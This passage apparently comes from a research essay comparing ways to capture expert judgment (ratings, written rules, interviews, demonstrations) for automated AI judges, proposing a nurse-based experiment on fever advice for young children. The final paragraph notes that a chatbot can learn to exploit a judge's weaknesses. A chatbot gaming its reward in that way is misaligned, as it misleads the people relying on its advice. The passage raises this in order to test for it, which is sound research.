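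Accuracy rose for all nine experts, from an average of 16 per cent to 27 per cent, when the researchers put a few of each expert's scored proposals in the prompt. Fine-tuning the model on each expert's scores raised the average to 33 per cent. Examples can show how harshly an expert scores without the expert having to describe it.

But the study put the examples in the prompt and added the criteria through model editing, so it doesn't show which kind of information is better. A developer building an automated judge would normally put the criteria in the prompt too. A fair comparison would have used the same capable model with the expert's criteria in one prompt, scored examples in another and both in a third.

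### Comparisons that limit people's time

A method can also look better because people spent longer on it. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) avoided this by giving each of 388 people five minutes. Some wrote a description of what they wanted, and others answered GPT-4's questions about their views. GPT-4 then used each person's description or answers to predict their judgments of new cases. The tasks were recommending articles, deciding when it is acceptable to steal bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept.

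Answers to GPT-4's questions produced better predictions than people's own descriptions in six of ten comparisons. For article recommendations, open-ended questions also did significantly better than having people spend the five minutes labelling examples. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. The written rule had left out an exception that became obvious when the participant saw a real case. However, participants were describing their own preferences, not making judgments that an outcome could prove wrong.

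In an older comparison, written rules worked better than labels. In a user study for *Snorkel* (2017), a system that labels training data with short programs, subject experts learned how to write rules, then spent two and a half hours writing ones to find married couples mentioned in text. Models trained with these rules had an average F1 of 30.4 out of 100, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours of labels from online workers. The experts may have done better because they knew more than the online workers, so the study doesn't show how experts should divide their own time between rules and labels.

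*BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) compared two ways of using the same expert. One author, an expert in fiction, explained judgments either in conversation with the other author or alone in writing. Three language models rated the reasoning in the conversations as much more natural, but the solo writing as denser in information. This is little evidence about which is better for training, because there were only 20 samples of each kind, the two authors were the only participants, and no model was trained on either. An hour of conversation produced 10 to 20 usable samples, which is a rough figure for planning.

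### An experiment with equal expert hours

A direct test would give each method the same amount of nurses' time and score the results against real outcomes. Researchers could recruit 48 nurses experienced with young children and randomly form 24 pairs, six for each method. Each nurse would work for four hours, for a total of eight hours of nurses' time per pair.

| Method | How the pair spends eight hours | What the automated judge receives |
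|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Scoring about 160 chatbot answers at three minutes each | The answers and their scores |
| Written rules | Writing and revising rules for judging fever advice | The rules |
| Critical decision interviews | One two-hour interview each, then two hours each checking the criteria | The criteria, with their conditions and examples |
| Demonstrations | Writing ideal replies to parents' messages | The messages and replies |

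The Bridge teachers took two to ten minutes to record their decisions and write a reply, so a pair might write between 48 and 240 demonstrations. Inferring guidance from experts' behaviour, which worked so well in the tutoring experiments, saves interview time, but somebody still has to record the behaviour. At the same rate, the 320 conversations given to GPT-4o would have taken teachers between 11 and 53 hours.

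Interviews need an interviewer and an analyst as well as an expert. If only the interview pairs had this help, any advantage they showed might come from an intelligent outsider spending several days thinking about fever. Every pair should have the same number of hours from an analyst, who could look for patterns in the ratings, clarify the written rules or infer guidance from the demonstrations. Every judge would have the same language model and length limit, as in the proposed experiment with editors, and would also get the official medical guidance.

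Two more judges would get no material from the nurses. One would get only the official guidance, and the other would also get advice the model had written for itself. Given the tutoring results, a comparison without the second judge would be hard to take seriously, because a method could do better than no added guidance and still add nothing the model couldn't have supplied.

For the test, the researchers could use old messages from parents to a telephone or online advice service, linked to later medical records. They might choose 200 children who had a serious infection and 800 who did not. Each judge would score a reply that advises care at home, with a low score meaning that home care is unsafe. The records have to cover children whom the service advised to stay at home, or the test will leave out the infections that nurses missed. The researchers should also classify the children by diagnosis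 rather than by how ill they became, since early treatment may have prevented severe illness.

Sending every feverish ten-week-old for assessment is correct even though most may turn out not to have a serious infection, so the researchers shouldn't count each healthy child whom a judge would refer as a mistake. To prevent a judge from doing well just by sending everyone to hospital, they could set every judge's passing score so that it rejects home care for the same proportion of healthy children, perhaps 30 per cent, and then count how many of the infected children each judge identifies.

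The overall result could still obscure the benefit of interviews. Suppose the judge with only the official guidance identifies 150 of the 200 infected children. The judges based on interviews identify those 150 and an average of 20 more, while the judges based on written rules identify the 150 and an average of 12 more. Overall, the judges based on interviews find 85 per cent of the infected children and those based on written rules find 81 per cent, which looks like a minor improvement. Among the 50 children whom the guidance missed, the figures are 40 per cent and 24 per cent. The researchers should plan this second comparison before they see any results, because tacit knowledge is most likely to matter in the cases the guidance misses.

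The best method may also depend on the time available. A pair's 160 ratings are probably too few to train a good reward model, but thousands of ratings might reveal patterns that no nurse could describe. Interviews probably produce the most common cues early and fewer new ones later. Repeating the experiment with 80 hours per group would show whether ratings or demonstrations catch up. The repeat could also include a group that spends half its time on interviews and half on ratings.

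Finally, because a chatbot can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, the researchers would train a copy of the same chatbot with each judge as the reward. The trained chatbots would then reply to a new set of past messages with known outcomes. Clinicians would record whether each reply told the parent to seek urgent assessment, without knowing which judge was used to train which chatbot.
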